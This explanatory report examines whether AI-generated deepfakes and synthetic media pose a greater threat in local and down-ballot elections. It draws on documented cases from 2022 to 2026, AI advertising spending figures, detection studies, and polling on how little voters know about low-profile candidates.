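# AI-generated fakes in local and down-ballot elections

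## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

AI-generated fakes in elections are images, recordings and videos made or altered with artificial intelligence that mislead voters about a candidate or the voting itself. The best-known ones show presidents and party leaders. But since about 2019, some officials, researchers and reporters have argued that the danger is greater in contests for mayor, school board or state legislature, where voters know little about the candidates and few people can expose a lie.

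### The terms

Synthetic media is any image, audio or video that people make or alter with AI, whether or not they mean to deceive. When Glenn Cook ran for a state legislative seat in Georgia in 2024, his website carried AI-generated pictures of smiling community members who do not exist, according to *‘Congress is pathetic’* (2024), an Associated Press story by Swenson, Merica and Burke. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In January 2024, for example, a deepfake robocall used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the state's primary.

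A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting a clip, slowing it down or giving it a false caption. Jackson and Conroy describe one in *Apocalypse later?* (2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The crude edit made Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, look drunk during a speech, and it spread fast.

Researchers define "deepfake" differently. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for highly realistic media produced by neural networks. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) apply it to any image their detector flags as AI-made, including memes and logo edits. Counts of deepfakes from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

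A down-ballot race is a contest for an office below the top of the ballot, such as Cook's. A low-profile race is one that gets little attention from the news or voters, whatever the office. The two overlap a great deal but not completely. Reporters follow the Los Angeles mayoral election closely, while a US House race in a district that one party always wins can get almost no coverage.

Most American cities and school districts hold nonpartisan elections, in which the ballot does not show the candidates' parties. Los Angeles elects its mayor this way. Voters in these elections don't get the information in a party label, which political scientists call a party cue. That label is often the only thing a voter knows about a local candidate.

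The United States has roughly half a million elected offices, of which only 537 are federal: the president, the vice president, 100 senators and 435 voting members of the House. Together with the fifty governors and the mayors of the biggest cities, these make up only about one elected office in eight hundred, and most of their contests don't draw national coverage. Other countries also elect many local officials. In October 2024, Brazil held elections for mayors, councillors and other local officials in 5,568 municipalities, with 150 million people voting, according to DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024).

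### Who has made the claim

David Kennedy, a security consultant and former hacker for the US National Security Agency, made an early version of the claim in *Deepfake Videos Pose a Long-Term Threat to Campaigns*, published in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections in about 2019. He doubted that the voters who saw a fake would also see the retraction, and asked how often the media would bother to cover such stories, "particularly in local races". Just before the 2020 presidential election, Brandon Purcell, an analyst at Forrester Research, made a related point in TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable*. He thought a believable fake of a candidate would probably be debunked quickly and widely, and worried more about fakes of local leaders giving out false information on how to vote.

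By 2024 anyone could clone a voice cheaply, and the claim became common. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who ran the watchdog group California Common Cause, made it at least three times that year. In The Hill's *Deepfakes raise alarm about AI in elections*, Stein noted that the press had quickly exposed the Biden robocall but feared that a similar call could go unchecked in a local race. Stein said the threat to local democracy "may be even more extreme" than to national democracy. In *Welcome to the first AI election*, a guide for California city officials, Stein, speaking to Hendershot, asked who would expose a deepfake of a mayor in a town whose newspaper had closed five years earlier. In a September article supporting a state bill against election deepfakes, Berman and Stein (2024) added that one or two votes can decide a local election.

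The fullest statement of the claim is in the Associated Press story of June 2024, where three people give different reasons for it. Josh Lawson, director of AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute, pointed to tight and obscure races, "where slight shifts matter" and where campaigns and newsrooms can often do less to correct a false story. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that voters unfamiliar with the candidates could be more open to believing false information. Zelly Martin, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, asked what recourse a local candidate has, compared with Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

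Swenson and colleagues give rough staff numbers to illustrate Martin's point. A local campaign might have a handful of staff, a competitive campaign for Congress dozens, and a presidential campaign thousands by the end. They also spoke to Adrian Perkins, a former mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, who thinks an AI-made attack advertisement was one of many reasons he lost the 2022 race.

Jackson and Conroy reached a similar view more systematically that October, though they wrote only that down-ballot elections "may prove to be less resilient". The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had interviewed nine people from technology, philanthropy, academia, advocacy and campaigns, surveyed a wider group, and then brought many of them together for a day in January 2024. Many of these experts doubted that a high-profile deepfake would have much effect, some because they expected national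 media to quickly debunk a fake of a presidential candidate. They were less confident about local races, where fewer journalists remain to debunk fakes.

A variant of the claim concerns officials who are not on the ballot. In a 2024 Politico article excerpted by Election Law Blog, Zach Montellaro described election workers as so obscure that nobody knows who they really are, so people may not notice when something seems off. This argument applies only partly to candidates, since someone running for county commissioner at least appears on leaflets and knocks on doors.

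By 2026, people were reporting local uses as well as predicting them. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI videos in state legislative races, and Republican strategist Brady Smith said in The Express Tribune (2026) that the technology was cheap enough for down-ballot candidates and local political groups to be using it.

Most of this is informed judgement, and some comes from people who were campaigning for a law. Lawson, Warner and Martin started from real conditions in local politics, such as thin coverage, small staffs and unknown candidates, and inferred an effect on voters that none of them quantified. The inference has several steps, and some may be true even if others are false.

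### Five links

1. **Voters hold weaker opinions of the candidates, so a fake moves them more.** The quantity to measure is the persuasion effect, the change in opinion or vote that seeing a message causes, in percentage points or scale points. Party is the obvious complication. A voter may know nothing about either candidate for the state House and still never consider voting for the other side.

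2. **Voters are worse at recognising the fake.** Here the measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of fake clips that viewers take to be genuine. Most Americans have heard the president speak often enough to have something to compare a clone with. Hardly anyone could say what their county commissioner sounds like.

3. **The fake reaches enough of them.** Reach is the share of a race's voters who see a given message. A small electorate is cheap to cover with texts or calls. But a race that bores reporters may bore everyone else too, and a clip that nobody shares does not get far.

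4. **Nobody corrects it in time.** Barry Burden, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told The Hill that the risk grows as election day approaches, because a fake might go uncorrected until officials have counted the votes. Even a prompt correction has to find the people who saw the original.

5. **The votes moved exceed the margin.** Lawson mentioned close races and low-profile contests together, but they are different sets. A Senate race can be close and famous. Plenty of council seats are obscure and lopsided, or have only one candidate.

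The overall estimate is roughly the product of the estimates for the five links, so one very weak link makes it low however strong the others are. Proof that a county has lost its newspaper supports only the fourth link.

A low false acceptance rate, meaning that few people take the fakes for real, would weaken the case but not refute it. An attack can do damage without fooling anyone, as a cruel cartoon can. The Shreveport advertisement carried a label saying that its makers had used "deep learning computer technology", and Perkins still believes it hurt.

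The claim also compares local candidates with better-known politicians, so a test has to include both. An experiment in which many people fall for a fake of an unknown council candidate shows that obscurity is the problem only if fewer people fall for a similar fake of somebody famous. Testing the claim about corrections takes the same comparison. NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* reports that more than a dozen members of Congress had no emergency plan for a deepfake either. If national politicians are better protected, the reason would have to be the staff they can put to work afterwards and the reporters who take an interest, rather than preparation.

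### More dangerous, more common or more harmful in total

"Fakes matter most in small races" can mean at least three things: that each fake is more dangerous there, that there are more fakes there, or that fakes do more harm there in total. People switch between these meanings. Swenson, Merica and Burke make the first claim in their Associated Press article *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*, where their own summary is that deepfakes "often can do more damage in those races". Smith was talking about how widely people use the tools. Stein's remark about local democracy sounds like a claim about total harm.

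Some invented numbers show how the harm done by each fake can differ from the total harm. Suppose a fake of a council candidate does three times the damage of a fake of a senator, but senators attract ten times as many fakes. Each council fake is more dangerous, but Senate races suffer more than three times as much harm overall. A small risk to each candidate can also add up to many cases. If one local office in a thousand were affected by a damaging fake, any given candidate would have little to fear, but there would be 500 cases across half a million offices, and few people outside the towns concerned might ever hear of them.

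A total also needs a unit. Counting votes moved will give more weight to big contests, which have more votes to move, while counting results changed may give more weight to small ones. Changed results are not equal either, because a Senate seat carries more power than a school board seat.

The available counts cannot settle how many fakes target obscure people, because of how researchers collect the cases. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, describe their Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which they built by starting from news reports of prominent incidents and following links from those reports. The database at first excluded audio-only fakes, which may be the easiest kind to make of a local politician. Prominent people such as party leaders featured in a plurality of the 232 images and 173 videos that Lin and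 colleagues drew from it. That pattern is surely real in part, but it also reflects the database's reliance on news reports.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, worth just under $80 million, by early September 2026. The project found them by following news coverage, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in its own tracking. It calls the figure an undercount and does not break it down by office.

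Some of the fakes that DFRLab catalogued in Brazil's municipal elections used the image of a prominent politician to support or undermine a local candidate. A voter who knows nothing about the candidate may know the politician very well, so not knowing the candidate doesn't make this kind of fake harder to spot.

The number of AI-made images is a poor measure of the harm they do. Livernoche and colleagues found that 5.9% of the election-related images on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around Canada's 2025 federal election were AI-made. On X, these images drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Most came from accounts with small followings. But realistic fabricated images drew more views than most other political categories.

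The study is less informative about local candidates because it collected posts from X using keywords such as the names of national politicians, and it did not examine video or audio. It warns that a few credible fakes could sway people in "tightly connected communities", which sounds like a description of a small town, but it did not test this.

### The case against

Sceptics argue that AI fakes of famous people have been few, and that liars do not need AI. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the flood of AI fakes experts had predicted for 2024 did not come. Viral falsehoods relied mostly on written posts, cheap fakes and pictures out of context. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, published in autumn 2024, called fake depictions of the presidential candidates "few and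 inconsequential". *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse*, by the reporters Dupuy and Ortutay, had already warned about simpler fakes in 2019.

If anything, the point is stronger in a small race, where an unsigned leaflet or a rumour may be enough to mislead voters. A deceptive website doesn't require a cloned voice or a synthetic face either. Epicenter NYC reports that before New York City's 2025 election for comptroller, somebody put up websites in two candidates' names that looked like campaign sites but attacked the candidates.

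Most of the 2024 record, however, concerns the presidential race. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, one of the researchers behind the deepfakes database, told Tuquero that misinformation about voting was unlikely to have been decisive in "at least the presidential election", which leaves open whether it was decisive in smaller contests. AI has also made forgery cheaper. The magician who made the Biden robocall said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar. A presidential campaign could always have paid for a skilled impressionist and a studio, but somebody with a grudge against a school board member probably could not.

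The fair comparison is between a deepfake and whatever its maker would have used instead, whether a leaflet, a doctored photo or nothing. A deepfake of a council candidate might do better than one of a president on all five links and still change no more votes than a leaflet would have.

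## Which local and state candidates have been targeted so far?

### Two mayoral races before 2026

One of the first deepfakes in any American campaign was a television advertisement in Shreveport, a Louisiana city of about 180,000 people. Adrian Perkins was running for re-election as mayor in 2022 when a rival political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) put his face on an actor's body. The actor played a high-school student whose principal scolded him for failing to keep communities safe and create jobs. Perkins told Swenson and colleagues that he had too little money and staff to counter the advertisement. His team decided to ignore it and keep campaigning.

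Perkins did not reach the runoff. He is "one hundred percent" sure that the deepfake affected his campaign, though he says it was only one of many reasons he lost. This is a losing candidate's judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the attack. The advertisement was satirical and disclosed its use of AI. It made ordinary complaints about crime and jobs, and an actor who looked a bit like Perkins could have played the same scene.

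Just before the first round of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, an anonymous Twitter account posing as a local news outlet shared a recording in which a clone of candidate Paul Vallas's voice seemed to shrug off police killings. The recording wasn't labeled as AI-generated, and people played it thousands of times before the account disappeared. Vallas's campaign denounced it as a fake. He finished first in that round with about a third of the vote, then lost the April runoff to Brandon Johnson by about four points. Nobody knows whether the fake cost him votes.

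Of the known cases, the Chicago recording best matches what people fear in local races, because it was anonymous, realistic and released very late in the campaign. But this down-ballot race was not low-profile, because Chicago has two daily newspapers and several television stations, and Vallas had once run the city's schools.

### Attacks on candidates in 2026

In the Republican primary for a Texas House seat, Kat Wall attacked the incumbent, Angelia Orr, with a satirical YouTube video. It combined deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping with a cloned voice and altered footage of Orr, and cast her as an ally of foreign adversaries. A narrator said only at the very end that it was a parody made with AI. Wall's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the campaign discloses its use of AI and uses it only for points it can document.

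The Tribune's reporter found several signs that the video was fake. The lips did not match the voice, the teeth were the wrong shape, and the clothes and setting closely resembled those in an interview Orr had given to a Waco newspaper four years earlier. A voter who had never seen Orr might have noticed the lips but not the teeth. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people mistake parody for the real thing because they are busy and scroll past the clues. The Tribune did not report how many people watched the video.

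Rob Imhoff, a Republican-backed candidate for the Deschutes County Commission in central Oregon, targeted his Democratic-backed opponent, Morgan Schmidt, with billboards over busy streets in Bend, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *AI twist on attack ads stirs partisan debate* (2026). One shows Schmidt in a gas mask and helmet at a 2020 protest against immigration arrests. Another shows a nonexistent newspaper, The Deschutes Chronicle, with Schmidt's name in a headline about higher taxes. The county has already hit its cap on property taxes, and commissioners can't exceed it without voters' approval.

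The billboards disclose the use of AI, but Schmidt confirmed that the protest photograph is genuine, so a driver who reads the label could wrongly doubt the photograph. The attack may not have hurt Schmidt. The race is nonpartisan, so the ballot doesn't show candidates' parties, but a picture of her at a protest against immigration arrests gives voters a fair idea of her politics. Schmidt said she didn't mind voters seeing her as an activist.

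In Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, a PAC posted a much more subtly altered photograph on its website and Instagram account. The PAC, Don't Rank Julia, opposed Julia Brim-Edwards, a county commissioner running for chair. The picture resembles a still from her 2023 television interview, except that her skin is more ashen, her expression is joyless and the leaves behind her have turned brown. Bobbie Regan, who had endorsed the candidate and donated to her campaign, complained to the state that the picture made Brim-Edwards look 15 to 20 years older.

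The PAC had not disclosed any use of AI. A donor who helped the PAC place advertisements said the website's designer had used Photoshop, not AI. But reporters found the note "made with Google AI" in the picture's metadata, and two online detectors also flagged it, according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026). The PAC took the picture off its website after OPB asked about the complaint, but it was still on Instagram the next day. A fact-checker would have had little to correct, because the picture makes the candidate look old and sour but contains no false statement.

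Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, posted many AI videos during his losing run in the Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District. OPB (2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating whether he broke the same disclosure law.

Alabama's secretary of state, Wes Allen, ran an advertisement in the Republican runoff for lieutenant governor in which an AI-generated raccoon claims to be the pet of his opponent, John Wahl. The raccoon also accuses Wahl of using a fake ID to cheat in elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*. Viewers can laugh at an obviously fake raccoon and still remember the accusation.

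So a label is a poor guide to whether an advertisement deceives. Wall's video was labeled but still attributed invented speech to a real woman. The picture of Brim-Edwards had no label, and it is hard to say exactly what a voter would have taken from it beyond a bad impression.

### Invented support

Some local candidates have used AI to make themselves look better, which can deceive voters just as well as an attack. Daniel Wong, the interim county judge of Fort Bend County, near Houston, was seeking a full term in the office, which in Texas heads the county government. On October 23, 2026, eleven days before the election, his campaign posted an AI-generated video on Facebook in which Black supporters thanked him for finding them work, buying them food and keeping their lights on. The county Republican Party also shared it.

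Viewers soon noticed that the speakers sounded alike, one wore a hat with Wong's name misspelled, and a roadside sign had illegible lettering. Wong's Democratic opponent, Dexter McCoy, called the video racist, and the campaign took it down. The campaign's communications director told Newsweek that a supporter, a Black Democrat, had made the video and sent it in (Pedler, 2026, *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*). He also said the people in it were real supporters who had consented, but Newsweek had not verified this. The correction was quick, but the fake was clumsy and the county is large and close to a major media market.

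Police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi on a forgery charge in June 2026, more than seven months after he lost the 2025 race for a New York City Council seat in Queens as a Republican. He is accused of using AI to make fake endorsements and news articles and posting them on social media. Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts and called the case an attack on free speech, according to WPLG's *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026).

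Some examples from before 2026 are milder. Swenson and colleagues mention a state senate candidate in Tennessee who used an AI headshot to look slimmer and younger, and a Philadelphia sheriff whose re-election campaign promoted fake news stories written by ChatGPT. Glenn Cook, the Georgia candidate with the invented community members on his website, also cloned his own voice to narrate podcasts. He said the time he saved let him knock on more doors.

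Unknown candidates may use AI most often to make generic campaign material. Inori Roy, who researched nearly every candidate in the October 2026 municipal elections in Toronto, Mississauga and Brampton, found that many of the more than 600 campaigns looked identical. The headline of her article in The Local, *Lessons From Covering Toronto's First AI Election* (2026), strongly suggests that AI was the reason. Generic flyers make it harder for voters to tell which candidates are serious, even though they don't slander anyone.

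### A genuine video that a newsroom called a deepfake

The local case with the narrowest result involved a real recording. Nafisa Fai, a Somali immigrant and a commissioner in Washington County, Oregon, was running to chair the county commission when she spoke at a community event in Minneapolis on October 10, 2026. A video showed an American flag hanging upside down behind her. Her critics spread the clip, and the Fox News commentator Sean Hannity shared it.

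The Oregon Journalism Project, a nonprofit newsroom, interviewed Fai on October 16. A supporter of her campaign then gave the newsroom a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. On October 19 the newsroom published a story that called the viral clip a deepfake. Readers questioned the conflicting images, and the newsroom obtained new ones showing that the flag had been upside down. It withdrew the story the next day, as it explained in its *Editor's Note, October 20*.

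By then the mistake had spread to other newsrooms. A news site in another part of the state had republished the story that morning and had to retract it too, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Editor’s note* (2026). The national outlet Axios used the false picture as evidence in a fact-check, and Slager (2026) mocked it for doing so in *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’*. Slager calls the picture AI-made, while The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) says only that someone had manipulated it.

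The episode resembles the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by calling a genuine recording a fake. But here a supporter supplied the false evidence and a newsroom made the accusation. Fai denied sending an altered image and said she had not knowingly stood in front of an upside-down flag.

Fai won by 745 votes after trailing by about 5,000 on election night, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*. With a margin that small, many things could have decided the race. The flag video may have lost Fai votes, the false story may have won some back, and the retraction may have lost them again, but the result can't show whether any of this happened.

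The Washington County case fits poorly with the argument that local races suffer because nobody is there to correct a lie. Reporters covered the story, but they reported that something true was false. Readers caught the error within a day, two weeks before the election.

### Fakes of famous candidates

The best-known deepfakes of 2026 showed candidates for the US Senate. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a realistic video of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat. In it, a fake Talarico recites social media posts that the real one wrote years earlier and comments approvingly on them. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a corner. In Georgia, the campaign of Republican Mike Collins made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports both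 cases.

In the autumn, a Republican group ran unlabelled deepfakes of Ossoff having beauty treatments, and the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists advertisements in six contests, all for the Senate, a governorship or the US House. In one of these, the New York governor's race, Bruce Blakeman's campaign had already put out a 43-second video of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolling through a park. Goldin (2026) noted in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the video carried no AI disclosure.

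These advertisements are at least as deceptive as the local ones, and some were far better funded. The clearest difference is in how the candidates replied. Ossoff condemned the deepfakes on C-SPAN and Talarico answered on NBC, whereas Perkins in Shreveport had to choose between answering the advertisement and doing his campaign's other work. This supports the point about resources, though it doesn't show that Ossoff's and Talarico's replies changed any minds.

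Local people also make fakes of famous politicians. In February 2026, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated ads against Governor Abigail Spanberger, who had taken office the month before. One mixed real footage of a speech with fake footage in which Spanberger promises "commie socialist Marxism". Reuters does not say whether the ads were labeled or how many people saw them. The case shows that a county committee can now make a deepfake, though this committee targeted the best-known politician in the state. DFRLab's cases from Brazil's 2024 municipal elections also included fakes of prominent politicians.

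A local election can also draw worldwide attention, as the 2025 race for mayor of New York did. Andrew Cuomo ran advertisements with AI fakes in that race, and they drew widespread criticism, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

### The advertising totals

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by late May 2026, 164 by early September and 220 by October 11. Spending on them rose from about $20 million to just under $80 million and then $137 million. Poynter, a journalism institute, later counted $187 million for the whole midterm campaign, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). That ratio implies a 2024 total of about $60,000, so some of the growth may come from better counting.

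AI advertisements still made up a small share of advertising spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) puts spending on all advertisements for Congress and governorships at just under $2 billion in late May, and the AI share at about 1%. Total spending had reached almost $3 billion by August 9, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, so the AI share in early September was under 3%.

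The totals are a poor guide to local races. By October, spending averaged more than $600,000 per advertisement on the Wesleyan list, which is more than most candidates for a county commission will ever spend. The list covers television and digital advertising, so it leaves out Imhoff's billboards. A free Facebook post like Wong's would add nothing to a spending total even if millions of people saw it. About 69% of the advertisements the Wesleyan Media Project had found by September had no AI disclaimer, but that figure shouldn't be applied to local campaigns.

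### What the counts miss

Incident databases have a different problem because they include only fakes that somebody has reported. Suppose reporters notice nine in ten fakes of senators and governors but only one in twenty fakes of council and school board candidates. A database with 90 fakes of senators and governors and 10 of local candidates would then reflect 100 actual fakes of the first group and 200 of the second. If reporters noticed half of the local fakes instead, the same 10 entries would reflect only 20. Nobody knows the true rates, but they are probably lowest in towns that have lost their reporters.

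The entries may not distinguish between offices. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes an entry titled *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026). Its summary describes deepfakes in US campaigns in general and names only the national Republican committee. It doesn't mention any candidate or level of office. Anyone counting entries would count this as one incident.

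The 2026 cases show the same bias. Four of them come from Oregon, which has little more than 1% of the US population. Fakes are probably not unusually common there, but the state has a public broadcaster that covers county races closely and a disclosure law that gives people a reason to complain.

All the local candidates attacked in these cases were running in constituencies of more than 150,000 people. None was running for a school board or a small-town council, where the danger is supposed to be greatest. Fakes in those contests may be rare or may go unreported, and it is impossible to tell which from the record.

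Livernoche and colleagues collected posts directly, instead of relying on reporters, to study Canada's 2025 federal election. They ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. Almost half of the AI-made images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and few people saw the harmful ones. On X, posts with AI-made images consistently drew fewer views than other posts, whatever the politics of the account.

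In a test on images from the same platforms, the detector recognised 77.9% of the fakes and 99.2% of the real pictures. If those rates held throughout, the true share of AI-made images would be about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight of the images it flagged would be real. Even with these corrections, AI-made images were a small part of what people saw.

The result is decent evidence that fakes attract little attention in a national election, but poor evidence about a town election. The researchers searched X for national politicians' names and, to limit spam, excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Both criteria would exclude a fake of a council candidate posted by a resident with 80 followers, even if half of those followers vote in the town. The study also did not cover local Facebook groups or text messages.

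To settle the question, researchers would have to start with the races instead of the fakes. They would draw a random sample of contests, from the Senate down to school boards, and ask voters in each to pass on every leaflet, text, call and post they received about the candidates. They could then compare how often fakes appeared at each level, including in places where no reporter was looking for them.

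## What do voters know about candidates in low-profile races?

Polls can show how obscure most candidates are, although the known cases don't establish whether obscurity makes a candidate more vulnerable to fakes. In the most useful polls, the same people answer the same questions about famous and little-known politicians, because answers to differently worded questions are hard to compare.

### How many voters can rate or name a candidate

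*Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll March 11* (2026) surveyed 850 registered voters in Wisconsin about three weeks before a state Supreme Court election. Interviewers named politicians and asked whether voters had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of each, or hadn't heard enough.

| Politician | Position in March 2026 | Voters who hadn't heard enough |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | 1% |
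| Tony Evers | Governor | 9% |
| Ron Johnson | US senator | 20% |
| Mandela Barnes | Candidate for governor | 43% |
| Josh Kaul | State attorney general | 56% |
| Chris Taylor | Supreme Court candidate | 64% |
| Maria Lazar | Supreme Court candidate | 68% |
| David Crowley | Candidate for governor | 76% |
| Andy Manske | Candidate for governor | 86% |

More than half of voters had no view of Kaul, even though he had won two statewide elections and 59% of voters said they followed politics most of the time.

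Voters may know even less than the table suggests. More than 80% hadn't heard enough about six of the candidates for governor, yet between 10% and 13% viewed each of the six unfavourably. Such similar figures suggest that some voters dislike politicians they have never heard of.

A race for the same office can be well known one year and obscure the next. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, which decided whether liberals or conservatives would control the court, 38% of voters hadn't heard enough about Brad Schimel and 58% hadn't heard enough about Susan Crawford, according to Bay News 9 (2025). In February 2025, 39% of voters had heard a lot about that year's race, compared with 12% in March 2026, according to the Marquette Law School Poll (2026). Control of the court was not at stake in 2026, but 75% of voters wrongly believed that it was, perhaps because many confused the new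 race with the old one.

Voters usually know who the candidates for governor are by the end of the race. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll (2025) surveyed 795 likely voters in New Jersey in the month before the 2025 election. For each candidate, only 2% didn't know who the person was, and about one in ten knew the candidate but had no opinion.

Only about 11% of voters can recall the name of their state representative, the political scientist Steven Rogers says in *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (Grossmann 2023). About 13% gave the name of their member of Congress instead. When Rogers gave Tennessee voters a list of four names, 22% picked out their state legislator, 16 points fewer than could identify their US House member. Random guessing would produce 25%, although people who declined to guess would have lowered the score.

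In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 1,500 people, at least a third didn't know their governor's name and at least 81% couldn't name their state legislators, according to Route Fifty's *State Government Civics Survey Leaves Many People Stumped* (2018).

Recalling a name is a hard test, because a voter who can't recall it might still recognise it on the ballot. But in an excerpt from *Accountability in State Legislatures*, Rogers (2023) also reports that when people were asked whether they could remember anything their representative had done for the district, 60% said no and another 18% didn't know. These questions were about people already in office, and most challengers are presumably even less familiar.

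School boards may be the most obscure. In a poll of 1,361 Chicago adults, 10% could name their school board representative, and about two-thirds didn't know that the city now elects its board, according to Chalkbeat's *Poll* (2025). Chalkbeat's *New poll finds wide-open Denver school board race* reports that 87% of 414 likely voters were undecided about the citywide school board seat in August 2023. The election was almost three months away, so some will have learned more before they voted.

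### What voters use instead

Most voters who know little about the candidates choose by party when the ballot shows it. Rogers compared the Democrats' gains and losses in state legislatures with those in the US House over the past century and found a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Voters' opinion of the president also predicts their choice of state legislator better than their opinion of the legislature does.

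In *Teams Without Uniforms*, Schaffner, Streb and Wright (2001) compared partisan and nonpartisan elections and found that nonpartisan ballots, which omit party labels, lowered turnout and led voters to rely more on incumbency. By Rogers's count, only about 2% of state legislators lose a primary and 6% to 10% lose a general election. It is hard to tell from these rates how much incumbency helps, because about 35% of legislators face no challenger in either election.

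Name recognition alone can help a candidate, as Kam and Zechmeister (2013) showed in three laboratory experiments in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*. Kam (2013) describes the effect as positive in races where people have very little information. People seemed to infer that a candidate they had heard of was more likely to win. The effect shrank considerably when they knew who the incumbent was, according to Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science research.

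Some votes depend only on the order of the names on the ballot. California draws a random alphabet to order the candidates in statewide elections, then rotates the order from district to district, so candidates listed first are no better on average than the others. Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery to measure how much being listed first increases a candidate's share of the vote. The gain was largest in nonpartisan races, at about three percentage points. Major-party candidates in general elections gained almost nothing, since voters who follow a party label have little reason to care who is listed first.

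In North Carolina, the order of names on the ballot misled voters who were looking for a party. Between 2004 and 2016, the state's judicial races had no party labels but shared a ballot with races that did. Many voters apparently assumed that the judicial candidates were listed in the same party order as those in the other races. When the order was reversed, about 13% of votes went to the opposing party's candidate by mistake, according to researchers cited in Carolina Journal's *Study*.

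Voters can also guess a candidate's politics from the gender or ethnicity that a name suggests. In *Race and Gender Cues in Low-Information Elections*, McDermott (1998) found that voters saw women and Black candidates as more liberal than white men.

*The Influence of Partisanship in Local School Board Elections* (Arnzen and Jacobsen, 2025) reports an exit poll of 839 people in Michigan and Rhode Island on the day of the November 2024 election. About 57% called a candidate's policies a top factor in their school board vote, and 48% named the candidate's party. Personal knowledge of the candidate came next, followed by time in the district and occupation. People like to give respectable reasons and are unlikely to admit picking the first name on the list, so policy may matter less than these answers suggest.

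### How much difference a party label makes

Ballotpedia (2025) has covered elections for about 66,000 local offices since 2023, and 58% of these offices were nonpartisan. The share is higher for school boards. According to Ballotpedia's *Rules governing party labels in school board elections*, 40 states leave party labels off the ballot in these races. Those states have 11,472 school districts, about 87% of the districts in its count.

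Arnzen and Jacobsen chose their two states to compare nonpartisan and partisan ballots. The four Michigan districts held nonpartisan school board elections, while the two in Rhode Island printed the candidates' parties on the ballot. Rhode Island voters were about 48 percentage points more likely than Michigan voters to choose the same party for school board as for president. Yet voters in the two states were equally likely to say they voted a straight party ticket. So at least some Michigan voters probably wanted to support their own party but couldn't tell which candidate belonged to it. Republicans failed to choose their own party's candidate more often than Democrats did.

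The effect of the label alone is probably smaller than 48 points. Six districts are a small sample, and the states differ in other ways. The researchers also inferred the Michigan candidates' parties from endorsements and policy positions, and any mistakes would make Michigan voters look less loyal than they were. Some Republicans who chose a Democrat may have done so deliberately. Lascher, Adams and Martin (2024), in *Researchers*, argue that voters will cross party lines in local elections when an issue affects them directly.

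The comparison still suggests why a party label limits what a fake can do. Suppose that 90 of every 100 voters in a state House race will support their party's candidate whatever they hear. A fake video of one candidate can sway at most ten of them, and only if they see it. In a nonpartisan race between two unknown candidates, most of the 100 may be open to persuasion. These numbers are invented, but the figure of 90 is plausible. In South Carolina's ballot records from 2010 to 2018, 90% of voters chose the same party for president and for the US House, according to the University at Buffalo. Split votes were more common in local races, even when the ballot showed parties.

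The party label offers less protection against a fake that discourages people from voting. A Republican who believes a damaging story about the Republican candidate may never consider voting for the Democrat, but can still skip that race.

Removing party labels also gives forgers more reason to fake endorsements. Michigan voters were about 15 percentage points more likely than Rhode Islanders to call endorsements important, and an endorsement from a party or a famous politician is a good substitute for a label. A fake endorsement could mislead voters who are trying hard to find the candidate on their side.

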